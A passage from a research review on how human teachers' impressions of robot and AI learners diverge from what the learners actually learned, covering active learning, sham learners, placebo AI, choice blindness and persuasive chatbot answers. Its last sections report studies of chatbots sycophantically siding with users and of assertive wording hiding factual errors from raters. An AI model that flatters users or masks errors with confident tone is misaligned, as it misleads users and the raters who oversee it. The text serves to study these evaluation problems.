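Simon spoke its questions, which at least made them clear. In an earlier pilot, described in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), it asked by gesture. It pointed at the piece to be replaced, looked towards the group that held the new piece, and lit up its ears in the new piece's colour. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misread them. They understood that Simon was asking for more examples, but not which ones, and red ears could be mistaken for a sign of anger.

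Those five took 32 minutes on average to finish teaching, compared with 22 minutes for the other four participants, two who understood the gestures and two whose robot made none. About 30% of the examples from the five taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16% from the teachers who saw no gestures. Chao and colleagues suspect that the gestures made people think Simon was keeping track of the lesson, so they stopped keeping track themselves. With nine participants, none of these results was statistically significant, and they are best treated as a source of hypotheses.

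Teachers in the pilot also estimated how accurately Simon had learned. One teacher, who had followed all of Simon's requests, was confident, correctly, that it had learned all four concepts perfectly. The other teachers' estimates did not correlate with accuracy, and some described a perfect model as "50% complete". When Simon stopped asking questions because it had nothing left to learn, even the successful teacher became "skeptical" and ran many extra tests. Another teacher sometimes "gave in" to Simon's requests out of "pity".

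A robot's behaviour can also help the teacher estimate more accurately what it has learned, if the behaviour carries the right information. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this in a sorting task. Each time the teacher picked up an object, the robot indicated the bin where it expected the object to go. The teacher could then see what the robot had understood without stopping to test it.

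In the online version, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The researchers compared three kinds of learner. One started out favoring no rule, one started out strongly favoring the nearest bin, and one could not represent shape. To measure the teacher's error on each rule, they converted the teacher's rating of how well the character understood the rule to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted how well the character actually did on it.

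| Kind of learner | Effect of feedback on the teacher's estimate | Effect of feedback on the learner's performance |
|---|---|---|
| No initial leaning | Closer to the truth for both rules | No significant change |
| Leaning towards the nearest bin | No significant improvement | Better |
| No way to represent shape | Closer to the truth for the shape rule | Worse |

When feedback improved the lesson, it did not significantly improve the estimate, and when it improved the estimate, the learner did no better. The learner that could not represent shape is like a coffee robot with no laptop feature. When its teachers had feedback, they kept trying and gave more examples of the shape rule. The extra examples did not help the learner, but the teachers eventually realised that it would never learn the rule, which is useful to know about a robot.

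In some lessons the character moved slowly towards a bin when it was unsure and quickly when it was confident. In others it always moved at the same speed, and teachers tended to overestimate how well it had learned the shape rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that people took the steady speed as a sign of steady confidence.

Feedback worked less reliably on a real robot. Seventeen students taught a PR2, a large two-armed research robot that turned its head towards its predicted bin. Nobody explained the gaze to them, but nine worked out that it showed the robot's prediction. The others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding. Gaze improved the robot's learning only when the students had understood it, and only those students made better estimates for the nearest-bin rule. Almost nobody noticed the changes in speed.

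In both versions the lesson without feedback came first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers fixed the order because teachers who had seen the feedback would use what they had learned from it in the other lesson. The comparison between the nine and the rest is also inconclusive, since people who can interpret a robot's gaze may be better teachers anyway.

### Options that look like progress

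A teacher who ranks a robot's suggestions will naturally judge its progress by how good they are. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, explain how this can mislead her. The usual method, information gain, chooses questions that the teacher can answer easily but whose answers the robot cannot predict, as Bıyık and colleagues' robot did. With the standard choice formula, that means options that have equal reward under the current weights but are far apart in ways those weights treat as irrelevant. Such options tend to score about zero on what the teacher cares about. As the robot gets closer to her true weights, it shows her mediocre behaviour more reliably, so she sees no progress even though its estimate keeps improving.

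A second method, CMA-ES, draws options from a region of possible behaviours and moves the region towards whatever the teacher ranks highest. The options get better, but they also look more alike, which makes them hard to rank. Dennler and colleagues combined the two methods in CMA-ES-IG, which draws many candidates from the same moving region, sorts them into clusters and shows the teacher the centre of each.

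The researchers measured accuracy with simulated teachers, whose true weights they knew, and opinion with 14 real ones. In the table, alignment is the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, and both alignment and regret are averages over 30 rounds of ranking.

| | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: alignment, 4 features | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Simulated: alignment, 32 features | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
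| Simulated: regret, 4 features | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Simulated: regret, 32 features | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.45 |
| Real: the robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Real: easy to use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Real: overall rank (0 worst, 2 best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

The real teachers taught a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot called Blossom to express happiness, sadness and anger. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same experiment, gives the wording of the questionnaire. The items on adaptation included "The robot has become more competent over time", and those on ease of use included "I find it easy to get the robot to do what I want". Both items record only how the lesson seemed to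 the teacher, though either could be mistaken for a measure of learning.

The teachers clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG, and the statistical tests support that even with 14 people. Whether it also learned their preferences better is unknown, because the researchers did not measure accuracy with real teachers, on the grounds that nobody can observe a person's preferences directly. With simulated teachers, information gain was significantly more accurate than CMA-ES-IG at four and eight features, and CMA-ES-IG overtook it only at 16 and above. The robot arm had four features and Blossom had six, so information gain may have learned the most about the real teachers, even though they ranked it last.

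That inference could be wrong, since real people rank less consistently than simulated ones and their preferences need not be a weighted sum of features. In further simulations, on four more realistic robot tasks with four features each, the gap was mostly small. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was no more than 0.03 worse than the other methods on any task. However, their table of averages shows a wider gap for designing a robot's voice, where information gain had an alignment of 0.85 and CMA-ES-IG 0.80.

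Showing people good options is not deceptive. In simulation, CMA-ES-IG's suggestions were better than those of the other two methods, and a teacher who sees improvement may be willing to teach for longer. But the finding that the simulated results "robustly transfer to real-world use cases" holds only for how the lesson feels to the teacher.

### Explanations and the effort of teaching

Merker and colleagues assessed performance and opinion separately, with one hypothesis for the learned reward, one for workload and one for preference. Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which suggests that the teacher was not attending to them. It then tells the teacher that it is uncertain how to handle such a feature, for example the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

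Twelve people taught a real robot arm in each of three ways. The robot either just asked for demonstrations, first performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers supplied the correct feature, so the experiment tested the explanation and not the robot's ability to identify that feature. They also told participants the task's four goals in advance, so the target was known.

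| | Request only | Robot performs first | Robot names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward (1 = full range of test paths) | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the hypothesis about reward was supported. Naming the feature led to a significantly better reward than either alternative, although the gain was only about 2% of the range. Workload did not differ significantly. Equal numbers of people preferred watching the robot perform and preferred the explanation, so preference alone would not have distinguished the two.

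The reward result depends on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. After an explanation, the learner treated the new demonstrations as most informative about the named feature and weighted them accordingly. Without that weighting, the reward after an explanation changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies the weighting, because otherwise there are no grounds for assuming what the teacher was thinking about. That is fair, but the result then reflects an explanation combined with a learning rule, and does not establish that explanations alone got people to give much better demonstrations.

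The explanation did change what people tried to do. Most said they had emphasised the feature it named, whereas people who had watched the robot perform often misidentified what it was missing. Participants' reasons for preferring a method had more to do with the experience of teaching. One liked correcting a visible path with the "smallest perturbation", and another found that an explanation made them "think a bit more". Someone who values ease could reasonably prefer the method that teaches the robot less.

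Workload ratings have so far been a poor guide to which interface teaches better. In Merker and colleagues' experiment and in the cup-and-ball study, the learned behaviour differed significantly but the NASA-TLX scores did not. Teachers' ratings of how difficult Simon was to teach did not differ significantly either, even though its accuracy did. The samples were all small, so the studies may have missed real differences in effort.

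The designs may also have hidden a benefit of explanations. Merker and colleagues point out that every participant guided the same arm through the same motion the same number of times, but they expect a good explanation to save effort mainly by reducing the number of demonstrations a teacher has to give. In a fairer comparison, people would teach until the robot reached a set level of accuracy and then report how tired they were.

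In Dennler and colleagues' experiment, people found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than plain CMA-ES. This fits the purpose of CMA-ES-IG, which shows people options that are easier to tell apart. It is unclear whether the easier method is also more accurate. With four features, plain CMA-ES had better alignment and regret in the first set of simulations, but CMA-ES-IG did slightly better on both measures in three of the four robot tasks.

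### Whether people recognise their own preferences

All of this assumes that people can tell whether a robot is doing what they asked. Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) tested that assumption in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, with 30 people and a pair of robot arms. The robot brought an empty spoon to the person's mouth, fitted a shoe and helped them into a jacket. Before each task, people chose settings from a short menu, such as how fast the robot should move and whether it should talk. The robot then did the task twice.

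For two of the three tasks, one run followed the person's choices and the other followed deliberately different ones. For the third task, neither run followed the person's choices. Each person then said which run had used their preferences, or that they were not sure.

Participants were right in 65 of 90 cases, or 72%, well above chance. When one run followed their choices, they identified it 47 times out of 60. When neither did, they correctly declined to pick one only 18 times out of 30, and in the other 12 cases they credited the robot with following preferences it had not used. Some explained afterwards that they had expected one of the runs to use their preferences, even though the researchers had warned them that neither might.

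On the same questionnaire, participants rated their agreement that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot was using their preferences. Agreement averaged 4.0 out of 5 when one run had used them and 3.3 when neither had. Canal and colleagues take this as support for the idea that following preferences makes assistance more pleasant. The question's wording makes that support weaker than it seems, because people could only answer about the run they believed had used their preferences, and they were sometimes wrong. Agreement still averaged about 3.7 across the 13 combinations of person and task in which someone failed to identify the right run. Separate ratings of each run, collected before anyone mentioned preferences again, would have been more convincing.

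The robot in this experiment took its instructions from the menu and did not learn, but the results give a rough idea of how well people notice when a robot departs from their wishes. When the two runs were deliberately different, participants missed the difference about one time in five, even though they had been told to look for it. A learner with one slightly wrong weight would presumably be harder to detect. However, the participants were healthy adults aged 20 to 39, some of them pretending to have an injury, and a person who depends on the robot every day might notice more.

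### Where opinion and performance agreed

| Study | What people were asked | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindemith and colleagues | Success, satisfaction, workload | Hits at cup-and-ball | Diverged: the faster learner earned no better ratings |
| Cakmak and colleagues, passive against questioning robot | Intelligence, enjoyment | Accuracy of the learned concept | Agreed: the questioning robot did better on both |
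| Cakmak and colleagues, estimates | Percentage of future objects the robot would get right | Accuracy of the learned concept | Diverged: too high for the passive robot, too low for the questioning one |
| Chao and colleagues | How well the robot had learned | Accuracy of the learned concept | Diverged for all but one teacher, in a pilot of nine people |
| Huang and colleagues, online | How well the learner understood each rule | Performance on each rule | Agreed more closely with feedback for two of three kinds of learner |
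| Dennler and colleagues | Adaptation, ease of use, overall rank | Accuracy with simulated teachers only | Not both measured in real teachers |
| Merker and colleagues | Workload, preferred method | Reward under a known target | Diverged: reward differed, workload and preference did not |
| Canal and colleagues | Pleasantness, which run used their preferences | Whether that guess was right | Not both measured: the robot did not learn |

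## Experiments with learners that do not learn

The robots in those studies changed as people taught them, so a teacher's rating could reflect the robot's progress, the experience of teaching it, or both. Researchers can separate the two by removing the progress with a sham learner, a system that they present as learning from the teacher but whose behavior they have fixed in advance.

Suppose the coffee robot ignores every push and plays back ten recorded trips. A teacher corrects it on each trip, and an observer only watches. If their ratings differ by more than chance, the difference must come from the act of correcting or from what the teacher believes the corrections achieve, because the robot learned nothing from either person. Without the observer's ratings for comparison, a high rating from the teacher might only mean that the recorded trips were good.

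### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, ran this comparison online with 153 people. They showed each person 90 photographs in three rounds of 30 and told them that an AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 photographs. Some boxes surrounded things that were not faces, and some faces had no box.

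About half the participants acted as teachers. They deleted wrong boxes, drew missing ones, and waited 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly updated itself. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and the researchers told them that nobody would look at their answers until the end. In both groups, some people saw accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, some saw it stay at 80%, and some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, but everyone saw the same total number of mistakes.

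The teachers gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy than the onlookers did, and they trusted it less (p below 0.01 for both). Trust here means agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably". The gap in trust was a little under half a standard deviation, by a rough calculation from the published test.

The researchers had expected teachers who saw an improvement to trust the system more than onlookers did, but they found no sign that the penalty depended on whether accuracy rose, stayed level or fell. With about 25 people in each of the six groups, they could easily have missed a moderate difference in the penalty.

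Participants noticed the changes in accuracy. Those who saw it rise said the system had improved, and teachers and onlookers did not differ significantly on this. The teachers also answered one extra question, on whether the system "correctly uses the information I enter". Teachers who had seen accuracy rise agreed more strongly than those who had seen it stay level. None of the systems used anything the teachers entered, so the first group was crediting its own teaching for a scripted rise in accuracy. An item like this one would fit in any study of subjective success.

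Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. A teacher moves quickly past a photograph the system got right but has to stop and work on one it got wrong, so the mistakes may influence her more when she estimates accuracy. The researchers also mention that the extra work may have annoyed the teachers. A third possibility is that the teachers expected their corrections to help and were disappointed. The experiment could not rule this out, because the teachers differed from the onlookers both in what they did and in what they believed about the system.

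### Separating the work from the belief

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three follow-up experiments. The first used the same photographs, with accuracy fixed at 80%. Participants either corrected the boxes or only marked them right or wrong. Independently of that, the researchers told them either that the system would update from their answers between rounds or that the answers were for later quality control.

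Whether people believed the system was updating had no significant effect on any measure. Correcting the system made people judge its change over time more negatively, but this effect was only just significant. The effect on estimated accuracy fell just short of significance (the paper gives p = 0.050, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.057), and the effect on trust was not significant. The abstract nevertheless says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which fits the 2020 results better than the new ones.

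The new experiment is also not an independent replication, because two of its four groups reuse data from the 2020 study. With 107 people, it could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. People who had heard that the system was updating were only mildly convinced that it correctly used their feedback, rating this 4.7 out of 7 on average. The result makes disappointment a less likely explanation of the penalty but does not rule it out.

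The other two experiments used a different task, in which part of the feedback was a matter of opinion. A simple text classifier labelled passages from textbooks as history or computer science and listed the five words that contributed most to its decision. The researchers had deliberately corrupted it so that, for example, it treated "hardware" as a history word. One group gave the system no feedback. A second group corrected its labels and rated how relevant the words were. A third group did the same and also chose a better list of words. The system reported to both feedback groups that it was updating, but its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

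| | Faces, 2020 | Faces, 2026 | Text, same order for all | Text, order varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Effect of correcting on estimated accuracy | Lower | Lower, narrowly not significant | None found (p = 0.39) | None found (p = 0.42) |
| Effect of correcting on trust | Lower | None found | None found (p = 0.43) | None found (p = 0.23) |
| Estimated accuracy over the rounds, with true accuracy constant | Not analysed separately | Fell | Rose | Rose |

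Honeycutt and colleagues propose that people who correct clear errors see themselves as repairing a faulty system, while people who give opinions see themselves as bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking. If that is right, the penalty may be small in value learning, where much of the teaching concerns preferences, though it might still appear when a teacher keeps pushing a robot arm away from an obvious spill.

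There is little evidence for this explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within an experiment, and that the text system, unlike the face detector, gave explanations. The text experiments also weaken the explanation, because whether a passage comes from a history book is a matter of fact. The second group was therefore correcting plain errors too, yet it showed no penalty. The third group worked harder than any other and also showed no penalty, which counts against the possibility that changing a label takes too little work to make an error memorable.

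The bottom row of the table may matter more for evaluations of value learning. In both text experiments, people believed that the system was improving when it was not, even the group that gave no feedback and had no reason to think it was learning. Varying the order of the passages did not remove the effect. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. A researcher testing a real learner on these passages, without a sham for comparison, would have seen ratings rise each round and could easily have taken this as evidence of learning.

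### What a description does on its own

A teacher usually hears something about the learner before teaching it. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested the effect of such a description when it is false. Their participants unscrambled letters to form words, and some heard that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, although no AI did.

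In the first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, one group heard that the system adapted to their mistakes, a second that it read their stress from a webcam, and a third that it did not adapt at all. The first group had higher expectations of their performance than the third, and afterwards they still rated their performance higher. The webcam group showed neither effect. In the second experiment, 75 people worked both with the supposed webcam system and without it. This time the webcam story raised expectations. People expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the system and 21.1 without it, and after finishing they still believed it had helped.

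| | Heard that it adapts | Heard that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: puzzles solved, mistakes story | 71.1% | 70.6% |
| First experiment: puzzles solved, webcam story | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Second experiment: puzzles solved, webcam story | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Second experiment: workload | 71.8 | 66.8 |

None of these differences was significant. The descriptions changed how well people thought they had done without changing how well they did.

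The participants were not teaching anyone, but like a teacher, they were told that a system would observe them and adjust to them. They also reported seeing the adjustment. In the first experiment, both groups with a supposedly adaptive system agreed more than the third group that the puzzles "have adapted well". Their reports also matched the details they had been given, since only the people told about the webcam were more likely than the third group to say that the system had responded to their stress. The people in the mistakes group believed what they were told even though they could have checked it by getting a few puzzles wrong on purpose.

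A description can affect performance too, though the effect is small in the one clear example. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, asked people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. When a sham AI was supposedly active, people responded in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Practice affected speed about three times as much. In value learning, a teacher who believes in the learner might pay more attention and give slightly better answers. Her belief would then improve correctness as well as her rating.

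Kloft and colleagues also tried to lower expectations by telling half of their 64 participants that earlier users had performed worse and felt more stressed with the system. Participants overall still expected to do better with the AI, and there was no clear difference between the two halves. In an online follow-up, people who had to show they understood the warning no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. Introducing a system modestly is therefore a poor way to control for expectation, and it would be safer to give every group the same description.

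Workload scores did not differ significantly in either of Kosch and colleagues' experiments or in Kloft and colleagues' main experiment. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses the NASA-TLX to compare two learners with different reputations, but the ratings of success usually collected with it may still be affected by those reputations.

The same thing seems to happen with chatbots. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered people a choice between a model with five stars for performance and one with three stars but a better energy label. Both were actually GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose the three-star model were less satisfied than the 105 who chose the other (a median of 5.3 against 6.0 on a seven-point scale) and thought the answers they got were slightly worse. But people picked their own label, so the groups may have differed from the start.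 For example, people who give up performance to save energy might judge AI more harshly in general.

### Defending a choice one did not make

A sham learner ignores the teacher's choice. A more drastic test is to reverse her choice, show it to her as her own, and see whether she objects. Psychologists call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in the kind of task used to produce training data for chatbots.

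Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. On half of the trials, a second page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why. On four of these trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It did not show the two answers side by side or identify which had been A and which B.

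Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer tracing the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which contained the false claim that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

That example is vivid but not typical. Wu sorted the explanations by the answer that their content matched.

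| What the explanation drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the answer they chose | 9% |
| The answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer on the page | 21% |
| Neither, only general praise | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people kept defending their real choice while looking at the other answer. They had probably not read the page closely, and nothing suggests that their preference had changed. Only the 21% clearly made up reasons for a choice they had not made. Language models sorted the cases, with a manual check, and counted a swap as noticed only if the person explicitly said so, so someone who felt that something was wrong but wanted to finish the task would count as blind. 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

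The choices may also have meant little to the people who made them. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs were probably close calls. In earlier experiments that Wu reviews, people noticed 13% of swaps when choosing between faces, but between a third and a half of swaps that reversed their answers to moral questions. A coffee drinker whose laptop had been ruined would presumably be even more likely to notice.

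Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether raters secretly notice a wrong label, because a rater who notices and keeps quiet leaves it in the data. This holds for labels that really are wrong, but the experiment swapped choices only after people had made them, so it does not show that ordinary training data contain many reversed choices. It does show that if a learner has a preference backwards and presents it to the teacher for confirmation, her agreement is weak evidence that the preference is right. This fits Canal and colleagues' finding that people sometimes credited a robot with following preferences it had not used.

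Checks on the learner can also miss the problem. Wu trained a small reward model on data with some choices reversed at random. Reversing 30% of them lowered the model's accuracy on unseen pairs by only 4.5 percentage points, although reversing 16% halved the average gap between its scores for the better and the worse answer.

### Does hard work make a teacher kinder?

In Honeycutt and colleagues' first study, people who did more work gave lower ratings. Effort justification, a long-standing theory in psychology, predicts the opposite. It holds that people who have worked or suffered for something come to value it more, because otherwise the effort would seem wasted.

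The classic experiment is *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959). Sixty-three female students volunteered to join a discussion group about sex. One group first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, a second group read much milder words, and a third read nothing. All three groups then listened to the same dull recorded discussion of sexual behaviour in animals. The first group's ratings of the discussion totalled about 98 on average, compared with 82 for the second and 80 for the third.

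Gerard and Mathewson repeated the experiment in 1966 with electric shocks in place of the reading. Severe shocks made people like the group more when the shocks were a condition of joining, but not when they appeared to be part of a separate study. The effect seems to depend on the person suffering in order to get the thing.

*The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) extended the idea to ordinary labour. People who had assembled a plain storage box offered $0.78 for it on average, while people who had only inspected a ready-made one offered $0.48. In another experiment, people who had folded an origami animal offered $0.23 for it, almost as much as the $0.27 that others offered for animals folded by experts. Those others offered only $0.05 for the amateur animals. The effect depended on finishing the work. People who had to stop halfway through assembling a box offered much less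 than those who completed it.

Later work has made it less clear that effort is the cause. *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023) summarises a study by Marsh and colleagues, which found that children value their own creations more from the age of five. The amount of effort that five- and six-year-olds put in made no difference.

The nearest tests with machines involve building or adjusting a system, which is not quite the same as teaching one. Tsumura and Yamada had people assemble a small Lego robot and found that this increased their empathy for it. They also describe a study by Sun and Sundar in which people who set up a robot themselves tended to rate it more highly. A sense of ownership and accomplishment raised the ratings, while the perceived burden of the process lowered them. In another study they describe, Wald and colleagues found that customising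 a chatbot had no direct effect on trust.

Two further studies come closer to sham teaching. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when they had controls for it, even though the controls did nothing. Honeycutt and colleagues cite another in which people who could adjust the weights of a system for recommending research papers found the same recommendations more relevant than people who could not. Effort justification predicts that people will think better of a system they have shaped, but moving a slider takes little effort, so a feeling of control would explain these results better.

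None of these studies varied how hard people had to work to train a learner. An effect of effort could also easily be confused with something else, as a recent study of creative work shows. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 250 people to recall one work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. People rated the AI-assisted work as less effortful and lower in quality, which looks like effort justification. The AI-assisted work also felt less authentic, but effort explained only a small part of that difference, much less than the belief that the work contained less of the maker's love.

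### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Effort justification and the memory of errors lead to opposite predictions about a teacher who works hard at correcting mistakes. In Honeycutt and colleagues' first study, participants did extra work only on mistakes, so effort and attention to errors rose together. To separate the two, a researcher could use the same 90 photographs but add work to some that the system got right. For example, the system might ask a person to trace the outline of 18 faces it had already found, supposedly to help it learn.

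The experiment would have four groups, which differ in whether people redraw incorrect boxes and whether they trace correctly found faces. All four groups would see identical outputs. The explanations predict different effects on the ratings in this design.

| Explanation | Effect of work on errors | Effect of the same work on correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error makes it memorable | Lower | None |
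| The work is annoying | Lower | Lower |
| People justify their effort | Higher | Higher |

The experiment would need roughly 160 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the gap in trust from 2020. It would need more people to show that the two kinds of work had different effects.

The older experiments suggest that a fair test of effort justification would also let some people volunteer for the harder version and use the finished system afterwards. Paid workers who correct boxes because the task requires it have no reason to justify the effort, since the payment already explains it, and they don't get to keep anything. A person teaching a robot for her own home chooses the work and keeps the result, so she may well judge her learner more kindly than Honeycutt and colleagues' participants judged theirs.

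### Adding a sham arm to a study

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two ways of teaching the coffee robot, pairwise choices (method A) and physical corrections (method B). An ordinary study would assign teachers at random to A or B and compare their ratings. A study with sham arms has four groups, two with real learners and two with shams. Each sham uses the same introduction, number of questions and pauses as its real counterpart, but at the end of the lesson the teachers in both sham groups watch the same recorded trips, whatever they taught.

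If the sham robot never improves, teachers may conclude that it is ignoring them. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies of human teams in which people lost trust in a decision-maker who asked for their views and disregarded them. Resentment would lower the sham robot's ratings and make the real learners look better than they are. A recording of someone else's successful lesson avoids most of this problem, because the robot visibly improves but not in response to the person watching. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards whether they believed the cover story. In Kloft and colleagues' experiment, only 27 of 64 fully did.

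Here is how the results might look, on a seven-point scale with illustrative numbers:

| | Real learner | Sham learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Method B | 5.2 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

In the ordinary comparison, A scores 0.4 points higher than B. But the two sham robots behaved identically, so the 0.8-point gap between their scores can only come from the methods themselves, for instance because pushing a robot arm is tiring. Subtracting this gap puts B ahead by 0.4 points. The gap is useful even without the subtraction, because it directly estimates the bias that favours one method over another, which an ordinary study cannot measure.

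Adding two sham groups means the study needs four times as many people for the same precision, because subtracting one noisy difference from another doubles the variance and there are twice as many groups to fill. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the study would need about 280 teachers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting B's lead. Few laboratories can have more than a thousand people teach a robot arm. An online study with simulated robots could recruit that many, and a smaller study with physical robots could still use two sham groups to look for a large bias.

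Subtracting the ratings for sham lessons from those for real lessons removes the effects that both share, including those of the description, the effort of teaching and any upward drift in ratings over a session. It removes them completely only if the effects simply add together, as the sum of rating components assumes. This assumption would fail if, for example, a tired teacher paid less attention to how well the robot had learned, because the effort would then change the difference that the researcher is trying to measure.

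Comparing a real learner with a sham cannot separate correctness from the other effects of learning. A robot that has learned may move more smoothly than the sham's recording, and a chatbot that has learned from a person's choices may have learned to agree with her. Both would raise the real learner's rating above the sham's without making it more correct. The comparison also does not correct for errors that the teacher cannot see, such as a robot giving the wrong weight to avoiding a laptop when she teaches it on a bare desk.

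## Experiments on fluent, assertive and agreeable answers

Experiments with sham learners keep the system's behaviour fixed and vary what the teacher does or believes. Other experiments give every rater the same job and vary how the system talks. If two answers have much the same content, but one is rated higher because it sounds surer or takes the rater's side, the difference estimates how much fluency or agreement adds to the rating. Most of this work uses chatbots, because researchers can change a chatbot's manner with a short instruction. The participants are mostly users rather than teachers, but a teacher who talks with a learner and then rates it can be influenced in the same ways.

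### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check chatbot answers for factual errors. Five language models wrote the answers, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write some answers authoritatively and persuasively and others cautiously and uncertainly. The researchers told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

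| Share of answers with a factual error | Cautious | No instruction on tone | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to crowdworkers | 7.1% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| According to the researchers | 12.5% | 20.3% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors in more confidently worded answers, while the researchers found more. Very roughly, crowdworkers reported errors half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers and a tenth as often in assertive ones.

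The researchers' own percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each kind, so each rate could be off by about ten percentage points. By a rough calculation, the difference in missed errors between assertive and cautious answers is a little over two standard errors. The difference between assertive and ordinary answers is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

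In an earlier part of the same study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The swap made the answer irrelevant but did not change whether its facts were true, yet the crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual. They seem to have let their overall impression of an answer affect their judgement of its factuality. A teacher responding to the questionnaire item "The robot did what I wanted" may do the same, so wording an item narrowly does not guarantee that the response will reflect only what the item asks about.

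Those models are long obsolete, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The result about readers may well still hold, since a confident mistake is no easier to spot when the rest of the text has improved. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have mostly varied agreement and warmth instead of confidence.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with the people who consult them. The 11 models they tested, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of test cases was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote, and the models still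 sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effect of such answers. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that took one of these two positions. The table gives the effect of the endorsing version, in points on seven-point scales.

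| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed source also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
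| Would consult it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

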